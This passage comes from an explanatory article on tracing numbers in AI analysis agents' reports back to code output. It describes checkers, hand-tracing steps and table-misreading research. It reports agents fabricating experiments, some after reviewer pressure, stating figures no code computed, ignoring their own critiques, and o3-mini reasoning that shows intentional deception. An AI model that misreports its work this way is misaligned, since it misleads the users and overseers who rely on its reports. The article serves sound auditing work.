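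The checker did not certify 126 of the 211 numbers, but 80 of those 126 were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would usually have been wrong. In the confirmation sample, 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable after weighting.

To find out why the checker missed some traceable numbers, the researchers examined 37 of them. In 13 cases, the checker found the correct entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the words about the others lowered the score. In 6, the files contained so many similar results that decoys matched equally well. In the remaining 18, another entry, often a log line or one with a vague name, scored higher than the correct one.

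Luo and colleagues avoid this mistake by using separate labels. Their program marks a claim as "refuted" only if evidence about the same quantity directly contradicts it. A figure for a different period or accounting basis is not enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, the program marks the claim as "unverified", which does not count as an error.

The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. The researchers ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's submissions, which contained 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. The researchers attribute the gap to real differences in traceability, because the checker found about half of the numbers labelled traceable both for Sol (50%) and for the other agents combined (49%).

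This explanation is doubtful for Astra. The checker's overall weighted recall was about 35%, but it certified 76% of Astra's numbers. With precision above 90%, it could do this only by finding most of the traceable ones, so its recall on Astra's papers was probably about twice the overall figure. Part of the gap may reflect how clearly each agent names its results and how many numbers it puts in a sentence. Astra's average also comes from only four submissions, with 113 numbers in total.

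### A second judge passed twice as many papers

GPT-6-Astra, which also powers one of the nine agents, judged the integrity of the benchmark's submissions. To see how much the verdicts depended on the judge, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. Claude passed 7 that GPT-6-Astra had failed and failed 1 that GPT-6-Astra had passed.

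The difference is more than random variation between runs, because when either judge graded a submission more than once, it gave the same answer on at least 93% of the criteria. Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's failing the fewest criteria, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models.

It is unclear whether Claude favoured agents built on its own company's models, because the differences between the groups of agents were not statistically significant. Claude failed agents on fewer criteria than the original judge did, by 8.6 percentage points for Anthropic's agents and 2.2 points for OpenAI's. But the original judge had failed OpenAI's agents on only 3.5% of criteria, so that rate had little room to fall, and it fell by a slightly larger proportion than the rate for Anthropic's agents.

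The sample is small, and Claude graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. The sample also included up to two passing submissions from each agent that had any, so neither 6 nor 12 out of 30 estimates the benchmark's overall pass rate. The two judges ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody reviewed the 438 criteria on which they disagreed, so the study cannot show which judge was more accurate.

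A judge can also miss errors by checking too few numbers. In the Claude Opus 5.5 agent's submissions that the automatic checker could process, the judge, GPT-6-Astra, marked an average of 93% of integrity criteria as passed, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers. Each submission had only about 2.4 criteria on tracing numbers, so the judge may have checked a few correct headline figures and left the rest unexamined. The researchers did not label enough of that agent's numbers to test this hypothesis.

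These findings come from one benchmark of scientific papers, and the confirmation sample had only 60 reported results. An agent that analyses a small spreadsheet will produce fewer chance matches, but it can still attach a number to the wrong group.

### Tracing a number by hand

A person can catch the main kind of error the checker misses by first reading the report's wording, then finding the result it describes in the code's output, and only then looking at the reported number.

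1. **Choose the numbers.** Include every number that a decision depends on and a random selection of the others, in case the agent was more careful with its headline figures. Leave out settings such as thresholds.

2. **Describe each number without looking at its value.** Write down the quantity, the statistic (such as a mean or a standard deviation), the group or method, the data, the period and the unit. For financial reports, Luo and colleagues also check the company, the accounting basis and the version of the source.

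3. **Gather the evidence.** Use only output that code produced. Set aside the agent's notes, earlier drafts and summaries, even if they contain the number.

4. **Find the result that fits the description.** If its name is unclear, read the code that wrote it. If several runs produced such a result, keep all of them until the order of events shows which run the report describes. Some agents make this step easier. The system that Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) present in *ScientistOne* attaches a source, such as a line in a log, to every factual claim in its working draft. The checker still has to confirm that the source describes the same quantity.

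5. **Compare the values.** Use the rounding rule. If the report gives an average and the files contain only the individual results, calculate the average. The auditing model in *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, does this by writing its own scripts to recompute results from saved output. If the right result has a different value, the claim is unfaithful, wherever the reported number came from.

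6. **If there is no agreement, search for the reported number.** Look first at the neighbouring rows and columns, the baseline, the individual seeds and earlier runs. A match in one of these places suggests misattribution. For a match somewhere unrelated, try a few slightly different values as decoys. If they turn up just as easily, the match means little.

7. **Record the verdict and the evidence.** Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose storing the evidence file, the field, the extracted value and the comparison with each claim. Another person can then repeat the check without searching again.

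Applied to four invented sentences about the loyalty offer, the procedure gives these results:

| Sentence in the report | Result that fits the description | Where the reported number occurs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Treatment customers spent $398.70 on average." | Treatment, `mean_spend`: 398.7 | Same place | Traceable |
| "Churn in the control group was 7.13%." | Control, `churn`: 0.0804 | Treatment, `churn` | Misattributed |
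| "Median spend in the treatment group was $355.10." | None | Nowhere | Not found |
| "Churn was 7.13%." | Unclear, because the sentence names no group | Treatment, `churn` | Undecided |

The last sentence is faithful if the surrounding paragraph is about treatment customers, but wrong if it refers to all customers, whose combined churn rate is about 7.59%. The checker should read that paragraph and, if it doesn't settle the question, ask for a sentence that specifies the group. For important numbers, a second person should repeat the check without seeing the first verdict, since even the study's trained annotator changed 5 of 20 labels on a second attempt.

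## Numbers that no code computed, and outputs the answer ignores

Sometimes the reported number appears nowhere in the record, and neither does any result that fits its description. *Beyond fabrication* found this less often than misattribution, but it is harder to interpret, because the number's absence from the record doesn't show how it got into the report. The agent may have displayed code without running it, worked out the figure while writing, or described an experiment it never did. In a related failure, the code prints the right result, but the agent ignores it in its answer.

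A checker has to tell these cases apart because they need different responses. Anyone can run the unexecuted code or redo the arithmetic, and the number may turn out to be right. If the experiment never took place, someone has to run it or delete the claim.

### Code that never ran

A model can send code to the interpreter, which runs it, or write the code in its reply, where it doesn't run. A reader who sees only the reply may not be able to tell whether the code ran.

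In KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, the data scientist Nate Rosidi put everyday business questions about three small files to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra for quick answers and GPT-5.6 Luna for slower ones. One file had 59 rows of sales by region and year. When he asked which region performed best, the answer was Asia-Pacific, with "$3.68M total sales" and 32% of all revenue. The reply included a snippet of Python, but the session log showed that no code had run. Rosidi computed the region's total as 3675.49, in a column with no stated unit, and its share as 30.4%.

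The digits of the total are right, since 3675.49 would round to $3.68 million if the column were in thousands of dollars, so the model probably didn't invent it. The model may have had all 59 rows in its context and added them up while writing. But nothing in the column indicates that the values are in dollars or in thousands, and the share is wrong.

The log shows whether the model ran the code in its report. For each code block, the checker looks for a call that submitted the same code, followed by its output. In a saved notebook, a cell that never ran has no execution count and no output. Rerunning the code can't show this. A correct snippet would have printed the right total for Rosidi, and seemed to confirm the model's account, even if the model had never run it.

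A script can run without executing all of its code. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs in which agents took a scientific task from the first idea to a written report. One task was to search for the settings that minimise errors in a quantum computer. The agent's script contained a real search, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. The search ran only if someone changed an option in the script, and nobody did during grading. The agent had apparently found the answer in an earlier session, and a comment in the script openly described this setup.

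*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case, involving a system that extends published machine-learning papers. In one paper the system wrote, the method section described a step that was optional in the code and that the experiments never used.

A coverage tool, which records which lines of a program run, would expose both problems. Without one, a checker can change the input data and rerun the script. If the result should depend on the data but stays exactly the same, the script is probably returning a stored value.

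### Figures worked out while writing

A figure that the code never printed, such as the 0.91-point gap in churn, can still be faithful to the output. Such a figure is unfaithful if the arithmetic is wrong or an input has no source.

Another of Rosidi's files listed 40 orders, of which 22 had arrived and 18 had not. The model ended its answer with a caveat that only "22 of 50 orders" had delivery dates and that 28 were still pending. No code in the session had computed or printed the 50 or the 28. Because 50 minus 22 is 28, a reader who checks only the subtraction will miss the error, but counting the rows in the file reveals it.

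A model that runs code can still misstate figures in its report. In a slower run on the sales file, GPT-5.6 Luna executed its queries but then wrote that Asia-Pacific was "more than 60% above" two US regions combined. Those regions total 3575.70, and Asia-Pacific was 2.8% above that. In the same passage, the model correctly put Asia-Pacific 32% ahead of northern Europe.

Fei and colleagues describe a case where the source of the number is easier to reconstruct. GPT-5-mini was estimating how much energy a small neural network would use before and after pruning, which removed half of its connections. It reported about 596 picojoules for the pruned network, but the results file listed 1191.4 for both the pruned and original networks, so the code's output showed no saving. When writing the report, the agent had halved 1191.4 to about 596 because it assumed the hardware would skip the removed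 connections.

Fei and colleagues call the figure invented and the assumption unstated, which is a little harsh because the report mentioned the assumption in brackets. However, the agent also concluded that pruning reduces energy use, which its own calculation did not support.

The checker should test a derived figure with the calculation that the sentence implies. "Combined" implies a sum, and "above" with a percentage implies a relative change. A match found by trying every possible calculation would prove very little. Twenty printed values form 190 pairs, and each pair has a sum, a difference, two ratios and two percentage changes, which makes 1,140 candidates. An invented percentage could easily match one of them.

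The same approach can sometimes show that a number with no source is false. One of the invented sentences about the loyalty offer was that the difference in churn was significant, with p = 0.03, although the agent had run no significance test. The printed table contains enough information to run one. Over both groups, the churn rate is about 0.0759, and the usual test for a difference between two proportions gives:

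$$z = \frac{0.0804 - 0.0713}{\sqrt{0.0759 \times 0.9241 \times \left(\frac{1}{5012} + \frac{1}{4987}\right)}} \approx 1.72$$

This corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. A checker could not verify a reported median this way, because the table contains only means. They would need the customer data.

It also helps to know whether the model had the data in its context. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) gave two open-weight models multiple-choice questions about time series (measurements listed in time order). In one setup, the models could reach the data only through code, and in another they also had the raw numbers in the prompt. A model judge then labelled what each answer was based on.

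About 94% of answers rested mainly on code, whether or not the models had the raw numbers in context. When models with the raw numbers did not rely on code, they usually read the answer off the numbers, and they were right 59.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% overall. When models without the raw numbers did not rely on code, they often guessed from the wording of the question. Their accuracy fell to 42.0%, compared with 63.7% overall, and was close to that of random guessing. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models skipped code more often on hard questions. But a model that had neither the raw numbers nor a summary of them from code had no data to calculate from.

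### Experiments that never happened

An agent can also describe a whole experiment that it never ran. Miyai and colleagues checked three papers written by their system against its code and result files. They found descriptions of several auxiliary experiments that the system had never run, in at least two of the papers. The system wrote these despite an explicit instruction not to include nonexistent results.

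The invented experiments did not affect the main results. They tended to appear in the analysis and in ablations, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Readers rarely examine these sections closely, and Miyai and colleagues warn that even human reviewers could miss the fabrications.

Fei and colleagues found a similar invention in a study of historical texts about heredity and environment. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported a "robustness check" that catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from another. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 features for one text and 11 for the other, which the agent had scored itself. A language model that graded the work gave it full marks on every dimension.

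Invented data are harder to catch when they enter before the calculation. Another agent in the same study was combining results from published feeding trials. It tried to extract the numbers from one trial, but got a reply that they were in images it could not read. The agent then estimated averages from fragments of text and an assumed baseline weight, and typed them into its code. The code ran correctly and printed effect sizes with confidence intervals, which the agent reported. A reader could trace every reported number to the code's output, even though nobody had measured some of the inputs.

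A checker can test for missing experiments by listing every experiment, comparison and robustness check in the report and looking for the run that produced each one. The record should contain a script, an output and the stated conditions, such as the number of seeds. The run should match the report's specific claim, since the historical study did contain scored features but not the 44 catalogued passages. The checker should also trace any data typed directly into the code, perhaps starting with comments that include words such as "assume" or "reconstruct".

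*DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 data-science problems, shows that the problem also occurs in ordinary data analysis. In some failed runs, agents reported accuracy scores, chosen settings or model configurations that their code had never successfully produced. The finding comes from reading examples, and the paper does not report how often this happened. It recommends checking every reported metric, chart and conclusion against the execution record.

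One of the paper's examples shows how that check can go wrong. A model judge marked a forecasting report as inconsistent because its metrics, including an average error of 77.28%, were "NOT produced by the code". But according to the judge's explanation, the code had calculated these metrics, and they differed from the reference answer, which gave an average error of 2.62%. The judge seems to have treated an incorrect result as an unfaithful one. If the code did print 77.28%, the agent reported its bad forecast accurately.

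### What the published rates count

Fei and colleagues had a judge agent inspect the code, logs, data and reports from all 800 runs. In 60.5% of the runs, it found claims that it could not trace to executed code or logs. In 72.1%, it found code that differed from the method the agent had described. These figures are the share of runs with at least one such problem, not the share of claims that were wrong. The claims include descriptions as well as numbers.

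Fabricated results were much less common, and the rate depended heavily on the model. Each model attempted 100 tasks. The judge found fabricated metrics, tables or charts in 3 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, 3 by Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 by Qwen3.7-Max.

The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs. About 85% of the failures it identified matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts had identified. These figures combine all 45 kinds of failure in the study, and Fei and colleagues do not report the judge's accuracy on untraceable claims or fabricated results alone.

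An older and higher figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 201 machine-learning research tasks. It reported that coding agents frequently produced "fabricated or invalidated experimental results", for example in 80% of cases. That figure includes invalidated results, which code can produce without anyone inventing a number, so it is not the share of results that agents made up. It also describes agents from the first half of 2025, so it is not an estimate for current ones. The benchmark is early evidence that fluent papers could hide bad experiments, but comparing its 80% with the 60.5% would not show whether agents have improved.

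At the other extreme, Rechtorík and colleagues found almost no invented numbers. Their judge recorded the following problems, among others, in the answers of models that could run code:

| Problem | Data available only through code | Raw data also in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted a computed result | 33% | 32% |
| Answered without enough evidence | 30% | 25% |
| Had trouble using the code tool | 6% | 4% |
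| Planned to use code, then answered without it | 3% | 2% |
| Gave an answer that differed from its reasoning | 2% | 2% |
| Introduced numbers absent from the data and output | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are rounded, and they don't apply to written reports. The models had to choose one of several answers, so they had little reason to state a number they had not computed. An agent writing several pages has far more opportunities to do so.

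There is also little evidence that the judge could recognise the rarer problems in the bottom rows of the table. Rechtorík and colleagues chose it because it agreed with 90.3% of their manual labels on 36 examples. A problem that affects 2% of answers would appear, on average, less than once in a sample of that size.

### Correct outputs that the answer disregards

When an agent ignores a correct output, a search for the right number will find it, even though the report gives a different answer. In an early review of wrong answers from the time-series study, one of the seven kinds of error was the model ignoring its own correct reasoning or code output when choosing an answer. The 2% in the table is the closest measure of how often this happened, but it includes any answer that differed from the model's reasoning, even if the reasoning was wrong.

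Much more often, the models used the output but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one question, a signal switched regularly between positive and negative values, and the model had to say how the length of each cycle changed. Its code correctly showed that the signal stopped changing sign halfway through. The model concluded that the pattern had ended there, but it had continued in a different form. The model relied too heavily on the output, so telling it to trust its code more would not have helped.

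In longer projects, an agent may disregard a result from an earlier run. In the study by Fei and colleagues, one agent concluded that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated. An earlier version of the data, with a stronger signal, had produced 100% accuracy. The agent considered whether the new data might be too difficult, then dismissed the idea. Its statement about the final dataset may have been faithful, but the agent used it to reject a general hypothesis that the earlier result supported.

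Agents also disregard their own criticism. Another agent forecast the energy needed to heat and cool buildings, and reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. The neural network had barely learned anything. Its $R^2$ was 0.076, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. In its review, the agent wrote that the comparison was "uninterpretable" because the neural network was almost certainly broken, but it left the 22.4% in the opening of the abstract.

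The most common failure in the study, seen in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw and delivered the work without fixing it. This category covers more than ignoring a computed number, since many of the flaws were in the design of the experiment.

A checker looking for ignored outputs should work out the answer from the executed output before reading the agent's conclusion. The checker should then look for other runs that measured the same quantity and for warnings in the agent's own notes. An agent can have a good reason to reject an output, such as a bug it found later. In that case, it should keep the reason and the corrected run in the record, and its report should include any rejected result that would change the conclusion.

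### Why agents do this

Agents may report results they did not compute because they are under pressure to give an answer, because training rewarded such reports, because they are careless, or because they are trying to deceive. Any of these could produce the same false sentence, so a reader can rarely identify the cause from the sentence alone.

The best evidence that pressure leads a system to invent results comes from Miyai and colleagues, whose system revised its papers in response to comments from AI reviewers. When a reviewer complained that there were too few ablations, the system often made some up, and its score rose. Telling it not to invent data did not solve the problem. Giving it detailed, well-organised summaries of the real experiments helped more, although it still made some things up. This suggests that the system invented data when it lacked the material to satisfy a request.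 They report no counts for this, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Pressure does not explain the 50 orders in Rosidi's file very well. The question was about delivery times, and the model added the caveat unprompted. The mistake did not make its answer look better either, because it implied that 56% of orders were still pending when the real figure was 45%, which made the data seem less complete than they were. Carelessness is a more natural explanation. If carelessness were the main cause in general, some errors should make the work look better and others worse, whereas the other three explanations predict more errors that make it look better.

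Nobody has counted the direction of errors across a large set of analysis reports. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a long-running experiment with 16 models working as agents and reports many self-serving falsehoods. This is some evidence that carelessness is not the only cause, but the observation is informal, and the agents did many kinds of work besides data analysis.

Fei and colleagues favour a form of carelessness as the explanation, arguing that agents write up the work they meant to do and never compare the report with the files they produced. One way to test this is to check the agent's original plan. If the plan included a reported experiment that never took place, the agent may have written its report from the plan. If the experiment first appeared after a reviewer asked for it, pressure is a more likely cause. Fei and colleagues also could not rule out that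 their fixed limits on time and text caused some of the failures.

Training could produce the same behaviour if it rewarded reports without checking the work behind them. The language model that graded the invented catalogue gave it full marks. In one set of reviewed machine-learning papers, Miyai and colleagues found more invented numbers and claims in two higher-scoring papers than in the one they selected. These examples show that some graders reward fabrication, but not that any developer trained a model on such grades.

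The Claude models with 3 fabricated runs each and the Qwen model with 36 ran in the same harness on the same tasks, which suggests that the difference comes from the models themselves. Fei and colleagues attribute it to capability, but training could explain it just as well. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same model before and after a particular stage of training.

A false statement is deceptive only if the model had some indication that it was false. The model's written reasoning can sometimes provide evidence of this. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out every step exactly. They report that on certain difficult requests like this, the reasoning frequently shows intentional deception. They suggest that OpenAI's training method could have caused the behaviour, but propose experiments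 to test other explanations.

AI Digest found no case in which an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did so, even though each model had run for dozens to hundreds of hours. This is compatible with Halstead and Westover's finding because they chose requests beyond the model's abilities, while AI Digest observed agents on longer and more varied work. A model can also mislead without writing that it intends to.

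The agent that estimated the missing trial data shows why evidence that a model knew its numbers were not measurements is not enough to show that it tried to hide this. The agent had been told that the figures were unreadable, so it had clear information that its replacements were not measurements. But it labelled them as a reconstruction in the code, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the substitution. A reader who saw only the effect sizes and confidence intervals would not have seen that label.

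## Misreading a table that the code printed correctly

An agent can run the right analysis, print the right table and then report the value from the wrong cell. In the loyalty example, the agent misread a table with only two rows when it wrote "The treatment group did better on both measures." Real output is often much longer, and the agent may have to find one value among hundreds, or every row that meets a condition.

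### How a table reaches the model

A person sees a printed table as a grid, but a model receives it as a single sequence of tokens, one row after another. The loyalty table arrives roughly like this, with a slash for each line break:

```
group n mean_spend churn / control 5012 412.4 0.0804 / treatment 4987 398.7 0.0713
```

To interpret 398.7, the model has to connect it with "treatment", two cells earlier, and with "mean_spend", eight cells earlier. In a table with 50 columns, the column heading for a value in the tenth row of data is 500 cells back.

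Models keep some track of their position in a table. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) identified features inside a language model that represent row and column numbers. But a model can also find its place by matching nearby text, which is less reliable. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models copy text partly by looking for an earlier passage that resembles what they have just written, then repeating whatever came next. If several passages look alike, the model may continue from the wrong one.

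Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. They chose data with repeating patterns, such as waves, and all three models made mistakes in a substantial share of the lists. In a separate test with strings of two symbols, accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) likewise found that frontier models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones.

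The direct evidence for the matching explanation comes from small models that Wen and colleagues trained, so the explanation remains a conjecture for frontier models. If it is right, tables of results are a likely place for mistakes, because neighbouring rows often share a method, dataset and metric and differ only in a seed or date.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, in two small open models. On 200 lookup questions, the models' middle layers tended to concentrate on a few cells. Those layers had missed the correct cell in 53% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers and 74% of Qwen2.5 7B's. In the remaining wrong answers, the model had focused on the correct cell.

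### Wrong values and missing rows

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides data referencing errors into two types. An incorrect citation is a value or label that does not match the table, for example because the model took it from the wrong row or column. Omitted information is part of the table that the statement needs but leaves out, such as one of the rows that meet a condition.

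In one example of incorrect citation, a model had to say which country in a medal table won the most silver medals. It answered the Soviet Union, with seven, but that was the country's number of golds. The Soviet Union won three silvers, and Sweden won the most, with four.

In another example, Qwen3-8B was checking a claim about scores for several language pairs. For Turkish to English, it gave one metric's score as 0.704 instead of 0.714 and another's as 0.744 instead of 0.762. Yang and colleagues call the first error a misquote, but both wrong values are in the next column, so the model apparently read one column too far to the right each time.

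In their example of omitted information, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. There were 17. The model went through the table four times, numbering the rows from one and then from zero, and answered 16 every time. It listed only six first places where the table had seven in a row. This resembles the copying failures on repetitive strings, although one example cannot establish the cause.

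A sentence can leave out a result even when every number in it is correct. If churn exceeded 8% in March, May and July, and the agent writes "churn exceeded 8% in March and May", checking each value against the table will not reveal the missing month. The checker has to list every month above 8% and compare that list with the sentence. A month may also be missing because the harness cut the table short before the model received it, which is a separate fault and needs a different fix.

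### How often small models misread tables

Yang and colleagues tested nine open models, which they describe as having 1.7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models received each table as text in the prompt and had no code to run. The main test was WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the models' responses, including their written reasoning, and checked long responses in segments. The judge received the correct answer because it sometimes accepted a misreading without one. In the medal example, it at first agreed that the Soviet Union had seven silvers.

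Three annotators with PhD-level training reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 92.67% of them on average. They were assessing decisions already made, which may have increased agreement. The sample also came from a set in which about half the segments contained errors, so the figure does not measure how many false alarms the judge raises when errors are rare.

| Model, on WTQ | Correct answers | Responses with a referencing error |
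|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.3% | 17.6% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8% | 35.5% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8% | 38.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7% | 46.5% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors. But Llama 4 Scout, one of the larger models in the table, did worst, so size does not explain all the results. The judge's mistakes matter most for the lowest rate, gpt-oss-20b's 5.7%. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of that model's clean responses, about half of its flagged responses would be false alarms.

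Training can also improve a model's accuracy without making it read tables more carefully. Further training on table questions turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into Table-R1-Zero-7B and raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 76.1%, but the share of responses with a referencing error rose slightly, from 17.6% to 19.3%. A response counts if it contains even one error, so a model that writes longer reasoning and cites more values has more chances to make one.

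The task made a large difference for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Responses with an error | Of those, correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| TableBench (questions about tables) | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| WTQ | 14.0% | 46.9% |
| SciTab (judging claims about scientific tables) | 14.1% | 65.6% |
| ToTTo (describing a table in words) | 18.5% | Not applicable |
| FinQA (questions about financial reports) | 33.6% | 56.9% |

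The table's format mattered less. On WTQ, 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained an error when the table was in JSON, 14.3% when it was in Markdown and 17.5% when it was in CSV. JSON repeats the column name beside every value, so the model does not have to look back to the header row.

Many responses misread a value but still reached the right answer because the error did not affect it. In the Turkish example, the model only had to decide whether 0.763 was the highest score, and 0.763 is higher than both the misread 0.704 and the true 0.714. Misreading a value is especially unlikely to change the answer to a true-or-false question, which probably explains the high figure for SciTab. On WTQ, about 7.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses both contained a referencing error and gave a wrong answer.

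These rates therefore don't show how often a written report would contain a misreading. Some of the errors occurred only in the reasoning, which a report may leave out. But a report usually states many values, and a misread value is unfaithful to the output even if the conclusion still holds.

### Telling the model to be careful

Yang and colleagues also told Qwen3-8B to use only the table, leave nothing out and make sure every value it cited matched the table. The share of WTQ responses with an error fell from 14.04% to 12.50%, and accuracy rose from 77.14% to 77.51%.

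The cycling example suggests why the instruction helped so little. The model was already trying to be careful and counted repeatedly, but after its first mistake it seems to have relied on its own list instead of the table. Yang and colleagues found that models often repeat an error in this way. An agent that rereads its draft report could also repeat its errors, so a check should use the code's output without the draft.

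### Filtering and resampling with a critic

A fresh attempt often avoids the error. Yang and colleagues used this in two ways, both with the help of a critic, which is a model that checks another model's responses for referencing errors. The critic was again Claude 3.7 Sonnet with access to the correct answer.

In the first method, filtering, a model answered each question eight times and the critic kept the responses with the fewest errors. Across all WTQ questions, this raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 79.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 56.2% to 62.9% for Llama 4 Scout. The gains were larger on questions where only some of the eight responses contained an error, with Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rising from 57.0% to 69.9%. Choosing the most common of the eight answers gave 64.1%, and choosing the most common answer among the filtered responses gave 73.1%.

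In the second method, resampling, the critic checked the response one segment at a time, and the model rewrote any rejected segment, with a limit of eight attempts. Distill-Qwen-7B gained the most, rising from 54.8% to 66.7% on TableBench. Qwen3-8B gained only 0.4 points on FinQA, although a third of its responses there contained an error. Wrong answers on FinQA may come more often from calculation errors than from misreading the table.

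In ordinary use, an agent's critic has no answer key, so these results are closer to an upper limit. For a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues built a 4-billion-parameter critic that receives only the table, the question and the response. They trained it on Claude's labels for Qwen3-8B's answers to WTQ training questions.

Training raised the critic's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.5% to 78.2%. Half of the 3,600 test segments contained an error, so a critic that flagged every segment would have scored 66.7%. The untrained model scored only slightly higher than that, and the trained one still made many mistakes. The labels in this test also came from Claude.

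Resampling with the small critic still reduced errors. On WTQ, the share of responses with an error fell from 14.0% to 10.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.0% to 30.6% for Distill-Qwen-7B, and accuracy rose by 1.1 and 4.5 points respectively. Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the critic on errors that a program had inserted, for example by swapping values between rows. This version improved on material similar to its training data but got worse on less similar material, such as FinQA.

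### Stronger models and larger tables

All of these results come from small models reading tables in a prompt, so they do not give an error rate for frontier models or for agents reading their own code's output.

*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest test of stronger models. It took 100 real tables, each with at least 50 rows and 50 columns, and asked models to retrieve a fact planted in one cell. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for GPT-5-Chat, which doesn't reason first. GPT-5 was a leading model at the time and still missed about one lookup in twelve, though newer models may do better.

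Extra columns lowered scores more than extra rows did. The older GPT-4o scored 81% with 50 rows and 5 columns, but only 43% with 5 rows and 50 columns. Across the broader benchmark, shuffling the columns also lowered scores more than shuffling the rows, although neither changes what a table means.

Format no longer matters much for the strongest models. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. GPT-5.2 scored between 57.3% and 58.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash between 65.0% and 65.7%. These scores are a poor guide to everyday accuracy because Ahsan and colleagues made half of the questions hard, partly by picking ones that these two models had often answered incorrectly. Ahsan and colleagues found HTML to be the safest text format for many models, while Xing and colleagues found that it lagged behind the others, so there is no good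 reason to expect one format to prevent misreadings.

Row order can affect whether a model finds errors in a table. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked models to find every row with a data error that could affect the answer to a question. They moved those rows within the table without changing their contents. GPT-5 Mini found all of them 43.9% of the time when they were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 also did better when the rows were near the bottom, by about 12 percentage points.

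All three models also missed rows more often when those rows were far apart. When the models could inspect the table with Python, position had a smaller effect. Finding faulty data is harder than copying a value, but missing one row out of several is the same kind of failure as omitting information.

Frontier models also struggle with spreadsheets. On *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 78% to 86% of questions about ranges formally defined as Excel tables, but only 48% to 58% of questions about ranges that just looked like tables. The two sets of questions were different, so the missing definitions may not explain the entire gap. On *GDP.xlsx* (2026), where an answer is often a set that must be complete and contain nothing extra, the best configurations scored under 40%. That benchmark also tests finding the evidence and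 reasoning about it, so the share of failures caused by misreading is unknown.

The closest study of models reading output from tools is *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about long JSON responses from online services, such as hotel searches. As the output grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large. Models did better when the relevant record was near the end of the output.

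Nobody seems to have measured how often current frontier agents misread tables that their own code printed. *DSAEval* groups errors in interpreting results with errors in charts. Rechtorík and colleagues' count of misinterpreted results includes cases where the model had read the output correctly.

### Printing output that is hard to misread

An agent that can run code can use it to search a large table instead of reading through the table itself. Kate and colleagues had models answer questions about JSON data either by reading it directly or by writing code to extract the answer. On questions that required filtering or combining records, all 15 models were more accurate when they wrote code. On the questions that required combining records, switching to code corrected 40% of GPT-4o's answers and introduced errors in 2%.

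For simple lookups, however, 10 of the 15 models were more accurate when they read the value directly than when they wrote code. Switching GPT-4o to code changed 14% of its lookup answers from right to wrong and corrected only 1%. But the models had one attempt at the code, whereas an agent can see that its code failed and try again.

For an analysis agent, the best approach is usually to have the code select the value and print it with a label. Suppose the company in the loyalty example has 40 regions, and the agent wants to report which had the highest churn and which exceeded 8%. Instead of printing all 40 rows, it can run this:

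```python
churn = customers.groupby("region")["cancelled"].mean()
high = churn[churn > 0.08]
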